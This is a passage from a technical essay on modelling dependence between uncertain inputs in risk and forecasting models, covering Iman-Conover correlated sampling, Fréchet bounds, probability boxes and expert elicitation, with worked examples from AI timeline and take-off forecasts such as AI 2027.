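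Other features of the episode are specific to credit markets. Issuers could search through thousands of securities for the ones a model misjudged, and billions of dollars were invested as a result. A forecaster can adjust the steps of a chain until the overall probability looks right, but nobody creates new steps to exploit the forecaster's errors. Traders can also infer a correlation, however imperfectly, from prices in credit markets, but no such prices exist for a one-off catastrophe.

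The missing tail dependence also matters less for a chain like Carlsmith's, whose steps are far likelier than the failure of a senior tranche.

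## Correlated sampling in Monte Carlo models

Froolow's survey model was a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The simplest programs draw each input independently, as Froolow's did. The assumption that inputs are independent is often wrong, and it is easy to overlook because the programmer doesn't have to state it.

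### Iman and Conover's method

Around 1980, researchers at Sandia Laboratories were modelling how radioactive material might escape from a waste store in bedded salt. The time until groundwater reaches the waste should depend on the properties of the surrounding rock, so the model's inputs should not all be drawn independently. *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (Iman and Conover, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator, gave a method for sampling correlated inputs. Iman and Conover published the method as a journal paper in 1982, and risk analysts still use it.

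One way to correlate two inputs is to replace the second with a weighted sum of both. This works for normally distributed inputs, because a weighted sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, but it distorts most other distributions. It also disrupts Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally likely intervals and takes one value from each. Sandia wanted that even coverage because a single run of a large model could take hours.

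Iman and Conover mix a separate table of scores instead, and use the result only to decide which input values go together:

1. Draw N values of each input separately, by any method.
2. Make a table of scores with N rows and one column per input. Each column contains the numbers 1 to N in random order.
3. Calculate T, the matrix of correlations that these columns happen to have by chance.
4. Find the Cholesky factors of T and of the target matrix C. These are matrices Q and P, with zeros above the diagonal, for which QQ′ = T and PP′ = C (the dash means that rows and columns swap places). Multiply the score table by the transpose of PQ⁻¹. This removes the chance correlations and puts in the wanted ones.
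5. Rearrange each input's values so that the smallest is in the row with that column's smallest new score, the second smallest is in the row with the second smallest score, and so on.

With two inputs, the first column of scores stays as it is. If a and b are the original scores, shifted so that they average zero, r is their chance correlation and c is the target, the new second score is

c × a + √(1 − c²) × (b − r × a) / √(1 − r²)

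Suppose a simulation has drawn five values for the months needed to cross one gap in AI capability (1, 2, 4, 7 and 16) and five for another (2, 3, 5, 9 and 21). The target correlation is 0.8. The random scores in the table happen to have a correlation of −0.6, so the formula becomes 1.25a + 0.75b.

| a | b | New second score | Its rank | First gap | Second gap, ordered by b | Second gap, ordered by new score |
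|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −1.75 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 5 |
| 0 | −2 | −1.50 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.75 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 21 |

The last column contains the same five numbers as the one before it in a different order, which changes the pairing but not the second gap's distribution.

The correlation is approximate. The new scores have a correlation of exactly 0.8 with the first column, but the rank correlation between the two gaps is 0.9 because the last step uses only the order of the scores. Later versions of the method usually replace the ranks with normal scores, which give the same order in this example.

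The error shrinks with more draws. Iman and Conover repeated the procedure 100 times with six inputs, two of which had a target correlation of 0.75. With 15 draws, the rank correlation averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.06. With 100 draws, it averaged 0.743, with a standard deviation of 0.009. In the waste model, which had 15 inputs and therefore 105 pairs, the largest error with 100 draws was 0.036. A user who wants a closer match can generate several score tables and keep the best one before any long runs.

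Iman and Conover's procedure helps even if the inputs are independent. The chance correlation between two randomly ordered columns of 100 values has a standard deviation of about 0.10. With a target correlation of zero, the procedure reduced that standard deviation to between 0.01 and 0.02.

### Sampling from a copula or a shared factor

A program can also sample from a copula directly. For a Gaussian copula, it draws correlated normal scores, converts each score to a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile of the corresponding input's distribution.

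The copula method generates each draw separately, so the analyst can add more runs later, whereas Iman and Conover's method has to reorder a whole batch at once. But the copula method needs a way to look up percentiles, while reordering works on any list of numbers, including historical records or another program's output. The two methods produce similar dependence if the reordering uses normal scores, because the result is then close to a Gaussian copula, which links extreme values only weakly. The analyst can't specify a stronger link between extremes with a table of target rank correlations.

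Another approach is to draw the shared factor first. In each run, the program might draw the general difficulty of AI progress and then draw every input from its distribution given that difficulty. The modeler has to specify how the factor affects each input, and the correlations then follow from the model, so there is no need to guess them.

If a probability chain is modelled with a shared factor for alignment difficulty, the analyst can pick out the runs where alignment was hard and see what happened in them. A correlation matrix has no such variable, so the analyst can't sort runs generated from it that way.

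### Impossible correlations

The correlations in a target matrix have to be consistent with one another, as in a Gaussian copula. Suppose an expert thinks the time needed for gap A has a correlation of 0.8 with the time for gap B and 0.8 with the time for gap C, but that B and C are uncorrelated. Each judgement seems reasonable, but the three can't all be true. A correlation of 0.8 means that B accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in A. If C is uncorrelated with B, it accounts for a separate 64%, which brings the total to 128%.

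A correlation matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the inputs has a negative variance. If each input has a standard deviation of 1, this matrix gives B + C − 1.6A a variance of −0.56. Cholesky factorization of the matrix fails because it requires the square root of −0.78.

The problem gets worse quickly as inputs are added. If someone chose the correlations at random between −1 and 1, 38% of the matrices for three inputs and 82% of those for four would be impossible. Experts guess much more sensibly than that, but they have to guess 105 correlations for a model with 15 inputs.

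There are several ways to repair the expert's matrix:

| Repair | A with B, and A with C | B with C |
|---|---|---|
| raise only the correlation between B and C | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| shrink all three by the same proportion | 0.71 | 0 |
| remove the negative eigenvalue | 0.72 | 0.03 |

Software usually does the last repair automatically. The program splits the matrix into independent directions, each a weighted sum of the inputs. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which is the variance in that direction, and the program sets any negative eigenvalue to zero. It then rebuilds the matrix and rescales it so that every input has a correlation of 1 with itself. More elaborate algorithms search for the closest valid matrix. Iman and Conover require every eigenvalue to be above zero, so a program preparing a matrix for their method would use a tiny positive number instead of zero.

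All three repaired matrices are only just possible, but they describe different beliefs. An expert who is sure of the two 0.8s but hasn't thought much about how B and C are related should choose the first, and one who is sure that B and C are unrelated should choose the second. An automatic repair is fine if it moves the figures by 0.01 or 0.02, but if it moves them by 0.1, somebody should go back to the expert.

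### What correlation does to a sum of times

In the table of five draws, the total time for both gaps runs from 6 to 23 months when the second gap follows the random order, and from 3 to 37 months after the reordering. The average is 14 months in both cases.

The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are correlated. The variance is not so simple:

Var(x + y) = Var(x) + Var(y) + 2 × cov(x, y)

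When gaps are drawn independently, an unusually long one tends to be offset by another that isn't. Positive correlation reduces this offsetting. If n gaps each have standard deviation s and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their total is s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

Suppose six gaps each take 8 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months, and their total follows a bell curve.

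| Correlation between gaps | Average total | Middle 80% of totals | Chance of less than 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 months | 39 to 57 | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 48 months | 28 to 68 | 6% |
| 1 | 48 months | 25 to 71 | 9% |

Correlation moves the earliest plausible date earlier and the latest one later. This matters a lot to anyone preparing for the possibility that AI arrives soon, because it raises the chance of crossing all six gaps within two years from negligible to about 1 in 16, even though the estimate for each gap stays the same.

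The median total stays at 48 months here only because a bell curve is symmetrical. Suppose instead that each gap has an 80% chance of taking 3 months and a 20% chance of taking 30. If the gaps are independent, at least one of the six will probably be slow, and the median total is 45 months. If the gaps are all fast or all slow together, the median is 18 months. The average is 50.4 months in both cases. Estimates of how long technical progress will take usually have a long upper tail, so correlation tends to make the median date earlier as well as widen the range.

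In a probability chain, which multiplies its inputs, covariance changes the average as well.

### The gaps in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, drew on a forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025). Their *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models starts from the date when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that benchmark and real work.

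The gap for longer tasks has its own sub-model. These are Lifland's estimates for the other six, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| handling large codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| working without outside feedback | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 |
| becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
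| anything else | 5.5 | 1 to 30 |

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that they drew the samples "with a positive correlation" because the difficulties of the different capabilities are probably linked. According to a footnote, they drew from a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation coefficient of 0.7 and converted the results to percentiles. This is a Gaussian copula, and a correlation of 0.7 between the normal scores corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.68. It is equivalent to a model in which a single shared factor accounts for 70% of the variance in every gap's score.

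The effect on these six gaps can be calculated from the lognormal distributions that Lifland's intervals imply. The average total is 68 months at any correlation, but the standard deviation rises from about 100 months if the gaps are independent to about 146 months at a correlation of 0.7. If the correlation were perfect, the percentiles would add up, giving a 10% chance of 4.3 months or less, a median of 24.5 months and a 10% chance of 151 months or more. If the gaps were independent, the median would be later than 24.5 months, and the chance of 4.3 months or less would be well below 3%, since each of the six would have to take less than 4.3 months. The correlation therefore gives some support to the early dates for which *AI 2027* became known, although the model then shortens these times to allow for AI speeding up research.

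Lifland and Jurkovic didn't report results for any other coefficient. In May 2025, Lifland listed how far seven changes to the forecast had moved its median date. For example, better modelling of diminishing returns to research had delayed it by 8 months in the model with gaps. None of the seven was a change to the correlation. Anyone who wants to test its effect can start from Jurkovic and Lifland's public code, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*.

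Some of the forecasters' reasoning suggests that a uniform correlation of 0.7 is too simple. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who gave their own estimates for the gaps, expected AI to have learned to plan well by the time it could handle long tasks and large codebases. They thought that if it got that far without learning to plan, planning could become the main obstacle to working without feedback. In that case, crossing the early gaps quickly would make a later one slower to cross, which is negative dependence. Lifland similarly guessed that large coding projects would already take AI 50% to 90% of the way to coping with poor feedback. A general factor such as the pace of research might still outweigh these effects, but the right coefficient would then be lower than for the general factor alone and would vary between pairs.

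The forecast also contains a dependence that no correlation coefficient covers, between the starting length of tasks AI can do and the chance that growth is "superexponential", meaning that each doubling in that length takes less time than the last. Lifland thinks superexponential growth is more likely once AI can do long tasks, and he warned users who enter a shorter starting length to lower the chance as well. His May update added a schedule that raises the chance as tasks get longer.

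### Take-off models

Tom Davidson's model of take-off speeds, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. It divides how much more "effective compute" the second kind of AI needs for its training by how fast developers increase the effective compute in their largest training run. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

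Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with correlated inputs, and singled out three correlations as the most important:

- a strong one between the growth of investment in different areas of AI, such as software and hardware research
- a medium one between the compute needed to train fully general AI and the distance
- a medium one between that compute requirement and investment growth, because a lower requirement means that spending starts from a lower base and has more room to grow

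The first mostly affects the speed, which is the sum of the growth rates of software quality, hardware quality and spending. If investment in all three is fast or slow together, the speed varies more, but its average stays about the same.

The other two make short distances go with high speeds. Take-off time is distance divided by speed, so this correlation changes the average as well as making the extremes more common, whereas correlation between the terms of a sum leaves the average unchanged. Suppose the distance is two or six factors of ten and the speed is 0.4 or 0.8 factors of ten a year, with each value equally likely. If they are independent, take-off lasts 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 15 years, with an average of 7.5. If the short distance always goes with the high speed, take-off lasts 2.5 or 15 years, with an average of 8.75.

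In Davidson's results, the median take-off lasted 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. He thought he had probably overestimated the correlations, which would spread the results too widely. His sampling never drew a value outside the range between his "conservative" and "aggressive" figures for each input, which had the opposite effect.

Discarding impossible combinations also creates dependence between the model's inputs. When a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, the program redrew every input except the training requirement until this was no longer the case. This lowered the median distance from 4 factors of ten to 3.3 and noticeably shortened the median take-off. Unlike Iman and Conover's reordering, discarding draws changes the distribution of each input,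 so the distributions behind Davidson's results differ slightly from the ones he entered. That is reasonable if the discarded cases really are impossible.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a newer model whose stages are linked by shared parameters. The code for *AI 2027* had separate programs for timelines and take-off, each with its own parameter file, so slow progress towards a superhuman coder in one run had no effect on the speed of take-off. The newer model uses the same formulas from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Its simulations vary the parameters from run to run, and a parameter can affect several stages. For example, if a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back research, it limits how much automated coding helps and can also slow the later stages.

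This lets a critic argue about the shortage of computing power, which is much easier than arguing about whether a coefficient should be 0.7 or 0.5. The structure also affects the results a lot. The new model's median date for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the old one's, mostly because it represents AI speeding up AI research differently.

A mistake in that structure would affect every run, and correlating the inputs would not reveal it. Lifland allowed for such mistakes by hand. He moved his own median date for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of unknown errors and partly because a lack of data might slow progress. He thought unknown errors would also tend to mean a slower take-off, but he gave more weight to factors the model leaves out, such as AI automating hardware production, and made his take-off forecast slightly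 faster than the model's.

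## What can be said when the dependence is unknown

Correlated sampling needs a correlation, and sometimes nobody has good grounds for choosing one. Even so, a forecaster who knows the marginal probability of every step can work out the lowest and highest possible totals, known as the Fréchet bounds. For n steps with marginals p₁, …, pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ total ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The probability that every step happens can't exceed the smallest marginal probability, because the least likely step has to happen whenever they all do. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). The probability that every step happens is therefore at least 1 minus that sum, which equals p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1).

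Both ends of the range can occur. Suppose six steps each have a marginal probability of 0.9, so that each fails in 100 of 1,000 imagined worlds. If they all fail in the same 100 worlds, the chain happens in the other 900. If each step fails in a separate group of 100, the chain happens in only 400.

| Marginals | Lowest total | Total if independent | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| six steps at 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
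| three steps at 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40, 0.95 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.40 |

The last row gives the bounds that would hold if Carlsmith's six figures were marginal probabilities. He states them as conditional probabilities, so the bounds do not apply to his total of 5.1%.

The lower end is above zero only if the failure probabilities add up to less than 1. For six steps, that requires an average marginal above 83%. Few chains that end in catastrophe have steps that likely, so their lower end is usually zero. The bounds can still be used to find contradictory estimates, such as a marginal of 90% for each of six steps and 20% for the whole chain. Whatever the dependence, those marginals put the chain at 40% or more.

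George Boole gave the limits for two events in 1854. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that they are the tightest possible without information about dependence, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004). The version for whole distributions, which limits every copula in the same way, bears Wassily Hoeffding's name.

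The probability that at least one of the events happens has matching bounds:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

When events are rare, not knowing how they depend on each other matters far less for the probability that at least one occurs than for a chain, where all of them must occur. Ferson and colleagues give the example of three events with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The probability of at least one lies between 0.003 and 0.006, a factor of two. The probability of all three lies between 0 and 0.001, and would be 6 in a billion if the events were independent.

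### Narrowing the range

People often know whether dependence is positive or negative even if they can't put a number on it. Two components with the same maker and repair history probably fail together at least as often as independent ones would. If a chain's steps are positively dependent, the product of the marginals is a lower bound on their joint probability. Six steps at 0.9 each then have a joint probability between 0.53 and 0.90, and three steps at 0.5 each have one between 0.125 and 0.50. If the dependence is negative, the product is an upper bound, as with the four aces.

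"Positively dependent" must mean that each step is at least as likely given that all the earlier steps happened as it is on its own. Positive correlation between every pair is not enough. Three steps that each have probability 0.5 can have a correlation of 0.12 between every pair and still all happen only 6% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. A shared factor that makes no step less likely guarantees the condition, as long as nothing else links the steps.

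Knowing the probability that each pair of steps happens together also narrows the bounds. In the two-state example, each of the three steps has probability 0.5 and each pair has probability 0.34. The first and second steps happen together in 0.34 of all worlds, as do the first and third. Both groups lie within the 0.5 of worlds where the first step happens, so they must overlap by at least 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.5 = 0.18, and they can't overlap by more than 0.34. The probability that all three steps happen is therefore between 0.18 and 0.34, compared with 0 to 0.50 from the marginals alone. The true figure is 0.26.

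Knowing how often each pair of steps happens together narrows the total less in a longer chain. In the earlier example of six steps at 0.5, where any two happen together one time in three, the total was between 6.6% and 25.1% because the steps were assumed to share one unknown probability. Without that assumption, it can be anything from 0 to 30%. It is zero if, for example, a final safeguard always stops at least one of the six steps.

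A forecaster may find it easier to put limits on the conditional probabilities directly. Suppose the forecaster thinks the three steps in the two-state example are positively dependent, and that no plausible state of the world would make any of them more than 80% likely. The second and third steps then each have a conditional probability between 0.5 and 0.8, so the joint probability is between 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. This rules out more than a third of the original range without requiring the forecaster to specify a correlation.

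Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, work with a range for the correlation between two events. They start from the usual correlation formula for yes-or-no events. If a correlation is impossible for the events' marginals, their method returns the nearest Fréchet bound instead of an invalid result such as a negative probability. If the correlation could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the method returns the whole Fréchet range.

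The marginals can also be ranges, such as the intervals some climate experts have given for the probabilities of tipping points. In one of the paper's examples, one event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the other between 0.45 and 0.5, and their correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4. The probability of both is then between 0.05 and 0.24. Assuming independence would narrow this range to 0.09 to 0.15, and knowing nothing about the correlation would widen it to 0 to 0.3.

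To use this method on a longer chain, an analyst combines the first two steps, then combines the result with the third, and so on. Adding the third step requires its correlation with the event that both earlier steps happen, which can't be calculated from the pairwise correlations alone. In the coin example, "the two coins match" is uncorrelated with heads on each individual coin but has a correlation of 0.58 with heads on both.

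### Probability boxes

Many models use quantities such as costs or dates, which need whole distributions. If nobody can justify a precise distribution, an analyst can draw two curves that bound the true cumulative distribution. The pair is called a probability box, or p-box, and calculating with p-boxes is called probability bounds analysis.

Very little information is enough to build a p-box. Suppose we know only that a disease outbreak will cost between 5 and 20 million, with an average of 10 million. The probability that it costs more than 15 million is then at most 50%. If it were higher, the average would be above 10 million even if every other outbreak cost only 5 million. The probability could also be as low as zero. Repeating this calculation for every cost level gives the p-box's two curves.

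The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what can be said about the distribution of a sum if only the distributions of its parts are known. G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981, and Williamson and Downs turned it into practical algorithms in 1990, which also work for p-boxes and for subtraction, multiplication and division. If F and G are the cumulative distributions of X and Y, then for any x

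F(x) + G(z − x) − 1 ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ F(x) + G(z − x)

The left side is the Fréchet lower bound on the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most z − x, which together guarantee a sum of at most z. The right side is the upper bound on the probability that at least one of these events happens, which a sum of at most z requires. The algorithm tries every x and keeps the tightest limits between 0 and 1.

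Suppose two gaps in AI capability could each take anything from 0 to 12 months to cross, with every length equally likely. The probability of crossing both, one after the other, within 6 months is 12.5% if their lengths are independent and 25% if they are perfectly correlated. The upper bound under any form of dependence is 50%. It is reached when both gaps take less than 6 months half of the time and, in those cases, a shorter first gap goes with a longer second one so that the total is exactly 6 months.

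Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 in a Gaussian copula will not give the full range for a sum. Ferson and colleagues list the belief that it will among the myths of risk analysis. They also show that a correlation coefficient gives little information about how two quantities with many possible values depend on each other. In their example, two whole numbers are each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. Learning that their correlation is zero hardly narrows the bounds on their sum, and doesn't narrow them at all in the tails. For two yes-or-no steps, however, the marginals and the correlation determine the joint probability.

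### The pressure tank

A standard example from a 1981 handbook of the US nuclear regulator shows where the width of the bounds comes from. A pump fills a tank with compressed air, and a pressure switch stops it when the tank is full. If the switch fails, a timer is supposed to shut the system down. The tank can rupture in three ways, with these probabilities per million uses:

| Cause | Probability per million |
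|---|---|
| the tank itself is faulty | 5 |
| the relay that controls the pump sticks | 30 |
| the pressure switch fails (100) and so does the backup shutdown (up to 160) | 0.016 if independent, up to 100 if not |

If all failures are independent, the tank ruptures about 35 times per million uses. Without assuming anything about dependence, Ferson and colleagues get a range of about 30 to 140. Nearly all the increase comes from the last row, so an engineer who wants a narrower range has to find out whether anything could disable the switch and its backup together, and can largely ignore how the other parts are related.

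Both Ferson and colleagues and Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also analysed the tank with a range for each component's failure probability. In a case with mixed assumptions, in which the failures of the switch and the backup had a correlation of 0.15, Ferson and colleagues got 29 to 41 ruptures per million, and Miralles-Dolz and colleagues got 29 to 66.

The two teams measured correlation on different scales. Ferson and colleagues used a Frank copula, another standard family, and a value of 0.15 on its scale makes the joint failure only about 12% more likely than under independence. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues used the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no events, and with failures this rare, a value of 0.15 makes the joint failure about 900 times as likely as under independence. Readers told only "we assumed a weak correlation of 0.15" could not tell which scale was meant.

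In the 2022 paper, dropping every assumption about dependence widened the range to between 25 and 191 per million. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues then replaced the relays' ranges with the kind of p-boxes that analysts derive from a limited number of tests, and calculated the probability that the tank would meet a safety limit of 100 ruptures per million uses. That probability was at least 96.9% assuming independent failures, at least 88% with the mixed assumptions, and anywhere from 0 to 100% with no assumptions about dependence.

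The last calculation still made one assumption, that the estimates themselves are independent, which leaves out the state-of-knowledge correlation. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues point out that analysts generally assume this correlation is absent, and show in a separate example that including it can change the answer as much as dependence between the events.

### Dependence in a decision model

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the approach to models too complicated to write as a chain of simple operations. The method divides each input's distribution into slices of known probability and combines the slices into cells. For each cell, it finds the lowest and highest results the model can produce. An optimisation program then spreads probability across the cells to make a bad result as likely, or as unlikely, as possible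 without changing any input's own distribution.

Iskandar's example is a decision about how many imported animals to test for a disease before admitting the herd. Infection probability is a p-box, as is the outbreak cost described above. The test's sensitivity (the share of infected animals it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy animals it clears) have precise distributions. Dividing each of these four inputs into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells. The table gives the highest possible probability of a loss above 3 million if ten animals are tested. The lowest possible probability is zero in every case.

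| Dependence allowed | Highest probability of a large loss |
|---|---|
| none | 47.7% |
| any kind between infection probability and outbreak cost | 50.2% |
| any kind between the two disease inputs and the two test inputs | 52.5% |

Dependence assumptions materially affect the results, as Iskandar concludes, but the vague information about infection and cost matters much more in this example. It makes the range 47.7 points wide before any dependence is considered. Better data on outbreak costs would probably help the decision more than better data on correlations.

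None of the paper's eleven scenarios allows every kind of dependence at once, so 52.5% is not the worst case. In one comparison, allowing any dependence between sensitivity and specificity lowered the upper limit on the median loss from 3.02 to 2.97 million. Dropping an assumption can't narrow exact bounds, so this decrease is probably numerical error, and other small differences between scenarios may be too.

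The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of p-boxes. Twenty p-boxes with only five slices each would produce about 95 trillion cells, so a large model would require sampling them.

### Whether the extremes are plausible

The probability of the whole chain is highest when the least likely step happens only if all the others do. This is always the case when later steps logically require earlier ones. If the steps are that a company trains a model, releases it, and gets a million users for it, the probability of all three is the marginal probability of the third. A forecaster who has good marginals for steps like these should use the upper bound as the answer.

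Physical causes can bring events close to perfect dependence. Ferson and colleagues mention components that share a supplier or go through the same fire, and suggest that assuming perfect dependence may then be more reasonable than assuming independence.

The lowest total requires failures to overlap as little as possible. Ferson and colleagues' example is a pair of safety systems in which one always responds first to a given kind of event and therefore wears out sooner. That is believable for two systems, but with six steps at 0.9, no two could ever fail together, which is hard to believe if anything like general competence affects them all. The correlation between any two steps would be only −0.11, though, so a forecaster who looked only at correlations might not notice how strange this was.

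In a more complicated model, the worst form of dependence may not be obvious. Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018) search for it by computer in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*, trying many copulas and keeping the pairs of inputs that affect the result most. If increasing each input always moves the output in one direction, the worst case they find is often perfect dependence between two inputs, but in other models it can be less obvious. The search covers only the copula families that the analyst selects, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

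### Whether wide bounds are any use

A range from 0 to 0.5 seems uninformative. Robert Williamson, whose work underlies much of probability bounds analysis, conceded that the bounds "can rapidly become quite loose", but he thought this showed how dangerous it is to assume independence just to get a single number. Ferson and colleagues agree, and recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and narrowing the range only as evidence comes in. Analysts usually start by assuming independence and look for reasons to depart from it.

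Wide bounds are a useful check on multiplying marginals without thinking, but some of their width can come from the calculation itself. Suppose two independent events have probabilities a and b, each between 0.2 and 0.8. If the chance of at least one event is calculated as a + b − ab, with each term varying separately over its range, the result runs from −0.24 to 1.56. Writing the same formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) gives the correct range, 0.36 to 0.96, because each uncertain number appears only once. Large fault trees often contain repeated numbers that no rearrangement can remove, and finding the tightest bounds for these trees can take an impractical amount of computing.

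Forecasters also usually know more than the bounds assume. A forecaster who is fairly sure that alignment difficulty affects several steps has no reason to take a total of zero seriously, and should at least use the bounds for positive dependence.

Whether the bounds are narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would certainly prevent, so it is worth buying if the total probability is above 10%. For six steps at 0.9, the total is at least 40%, so the precaution is worth buying whatever the dependence. For three steps at 0.5, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, so the bounds don't settle the decision. Learning only that the dependence is positive raises the lower bound to 12.5%, which is enough to justify the precaution.

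If the range still includes the threshold, the decision-maker needs another rule. Iskandar describes one, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. In the three-step example, that would mean paying up to half of the possible loss for protection, even if the forecaster considers perfect dependence very unlikely.

The alternative is to assign a probability to each possible kind of dependence. Zhang and Shields (2018), in *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence*, do this for engineering materials, weighting several candidate copulas by how well they fit a small set of measurements. A forecaster without measurements would have to choose the weights by judgement. Someone who thinks the three steps are equally likely to be independent or to follow the two-state example would average 0.125 and 0.26 to get about 0.19.

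## Asking experts how quantities depend on each other

A forecaster who has no data on dependence has to rely on judgement, their own or an expert's. There are several ways to ask an expert how two quantities are related, and people find some much harder than others. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, reviewed these methods and found 53 case studies that had used them.

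### Ways to ask

In Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast for *AI 2027*, Lifland's median was 3 months for AI to learn to handle large codebases and 6 months to learn to work without outside feedback. The two forecasters chose a correlation of 0.7 between the normal scores of these times. An interviewer could instead have asked them any of the questions in the table below. The last column gives the answer that matches a score correlation of 0.7.

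| Kind of question | Wording | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| correlation coefficient | What is the rank correlation between the two times, from −1 to 1? | 0.68 |
| verbal scale | How are the two times related, from 1 (very strong negative) through 4 (not at all) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 6 |
| same side of the medians | What is the chance that both times are longer than your medians, or both shorter? | 75% |
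| conditional median | Suppose large codebases take 18 months. What is now your median for working without feedback? | 25 months |
| conditional exceedance at the median | Suppose large codebases take more than 3 months. What is the chance that working without feedback takes more than 6? | 75% |
| conditional exceedance in the tail | Suppose large codebases take more than 18 months. What is the chance that working without feedback takes more than 45? | 47% |

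The 18 and 45 months are Lifland's 90th percentiles. The answer to the conditional median question should be well below 45 months, because an extreme value of one quantity usually goes with a less extreme value of the other. Experts who don't know about this effect, called regression towards the mean, will tend to answer too high.

Another method is to ask experts about two cases from a population, such as the chance that the taller of two people is also the heavier. This works well for people, but there is no population of worlds in which AI learned to handle large codebases, so experts have no pairs of cases to compare.

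### Turning an answer into a correlation

Let q be the chance that one quantity is above its median given that the other is above its own. Under a Gaussian copula, if the first quantity's score is Z, the second's is ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ²) × ε, where ε is an independent standard normal draw.

Plot each possible outcome as a point with coordinates Z and ε. All directions from the centre are equally likely. The first quantity is above its median in one half of the plane, and the second is above its median in another half. The angle between the two halves is arccos(ρ), so the share of the first half that also lies in the second is

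q = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = sin(π × (q − ½))

Answers of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% therefore give score correlations of 0.31, 0.59, 0.81 and 0.95. The formula is most sensitive near 50%, where rounding an answer by 5 percentage points shifts the correlation by 0.16.

The same formula works for the question of how likely both quantities are to fall on the same side of their medians. Each quantity is above its median half of the time, so "both above" and "both below" must be equally likely. An expert should therefore give the same answer to both questions, whatever the copula.

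Asking about medians also makes one common mistake harmless. People often confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. In the commuter example, the probability of a late train given rain was 60%, but the probability of rain given a late train was 80%. When A and B are each "this quantity is above its median", the two probabilities are always equal.

Copulas that agree at the medians can still differ in the tails, so an analyst who cares about extremes has to ask experts about the tails separately.

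For the steps of a probability chain, an expert's answer often needs no conversion, because the chain rule uses the chance of each step given the earlier ones. An analyst needs the correlation only to build a copula. The formula gives that correlation only if both steps have a marginal probability of 0.5. Otherwise, a program has to search for the correlation that reproduces the expert's answer.

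### Answers that contradict each other

Some answers are impossible even when considered alone. For example, the chance that two times both fall in the shortest 30% of their ranges can't be more than 30%. Contradictions between answers are harder to notice.

Suppose an expert says that A and B fall on the same side of their medians 80% of the time, that A and C do too, and that B and C are unrelated. A and B are then on opposite sides 20% of the time, and so are A and C. B and C can be on opposite sides only when one of them is on the opposite side from A, which happens at most 40% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would be on opposite sides 50% of the time, so no copula fits all three answers.

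This gives an interviewer a check that doesn't need a computer. For any three quantities, no pair's chance of falling on opposite sides can exceed the sum of the other two pairs' chances. The three chances also can't total more than 200%, because at most two of the three pairs can be on opposite sides at once. With three quantities and a Gaussian copula, these checks catch every impossible set of correlations. With four or more, a program also has to check the whole correlation matrix.

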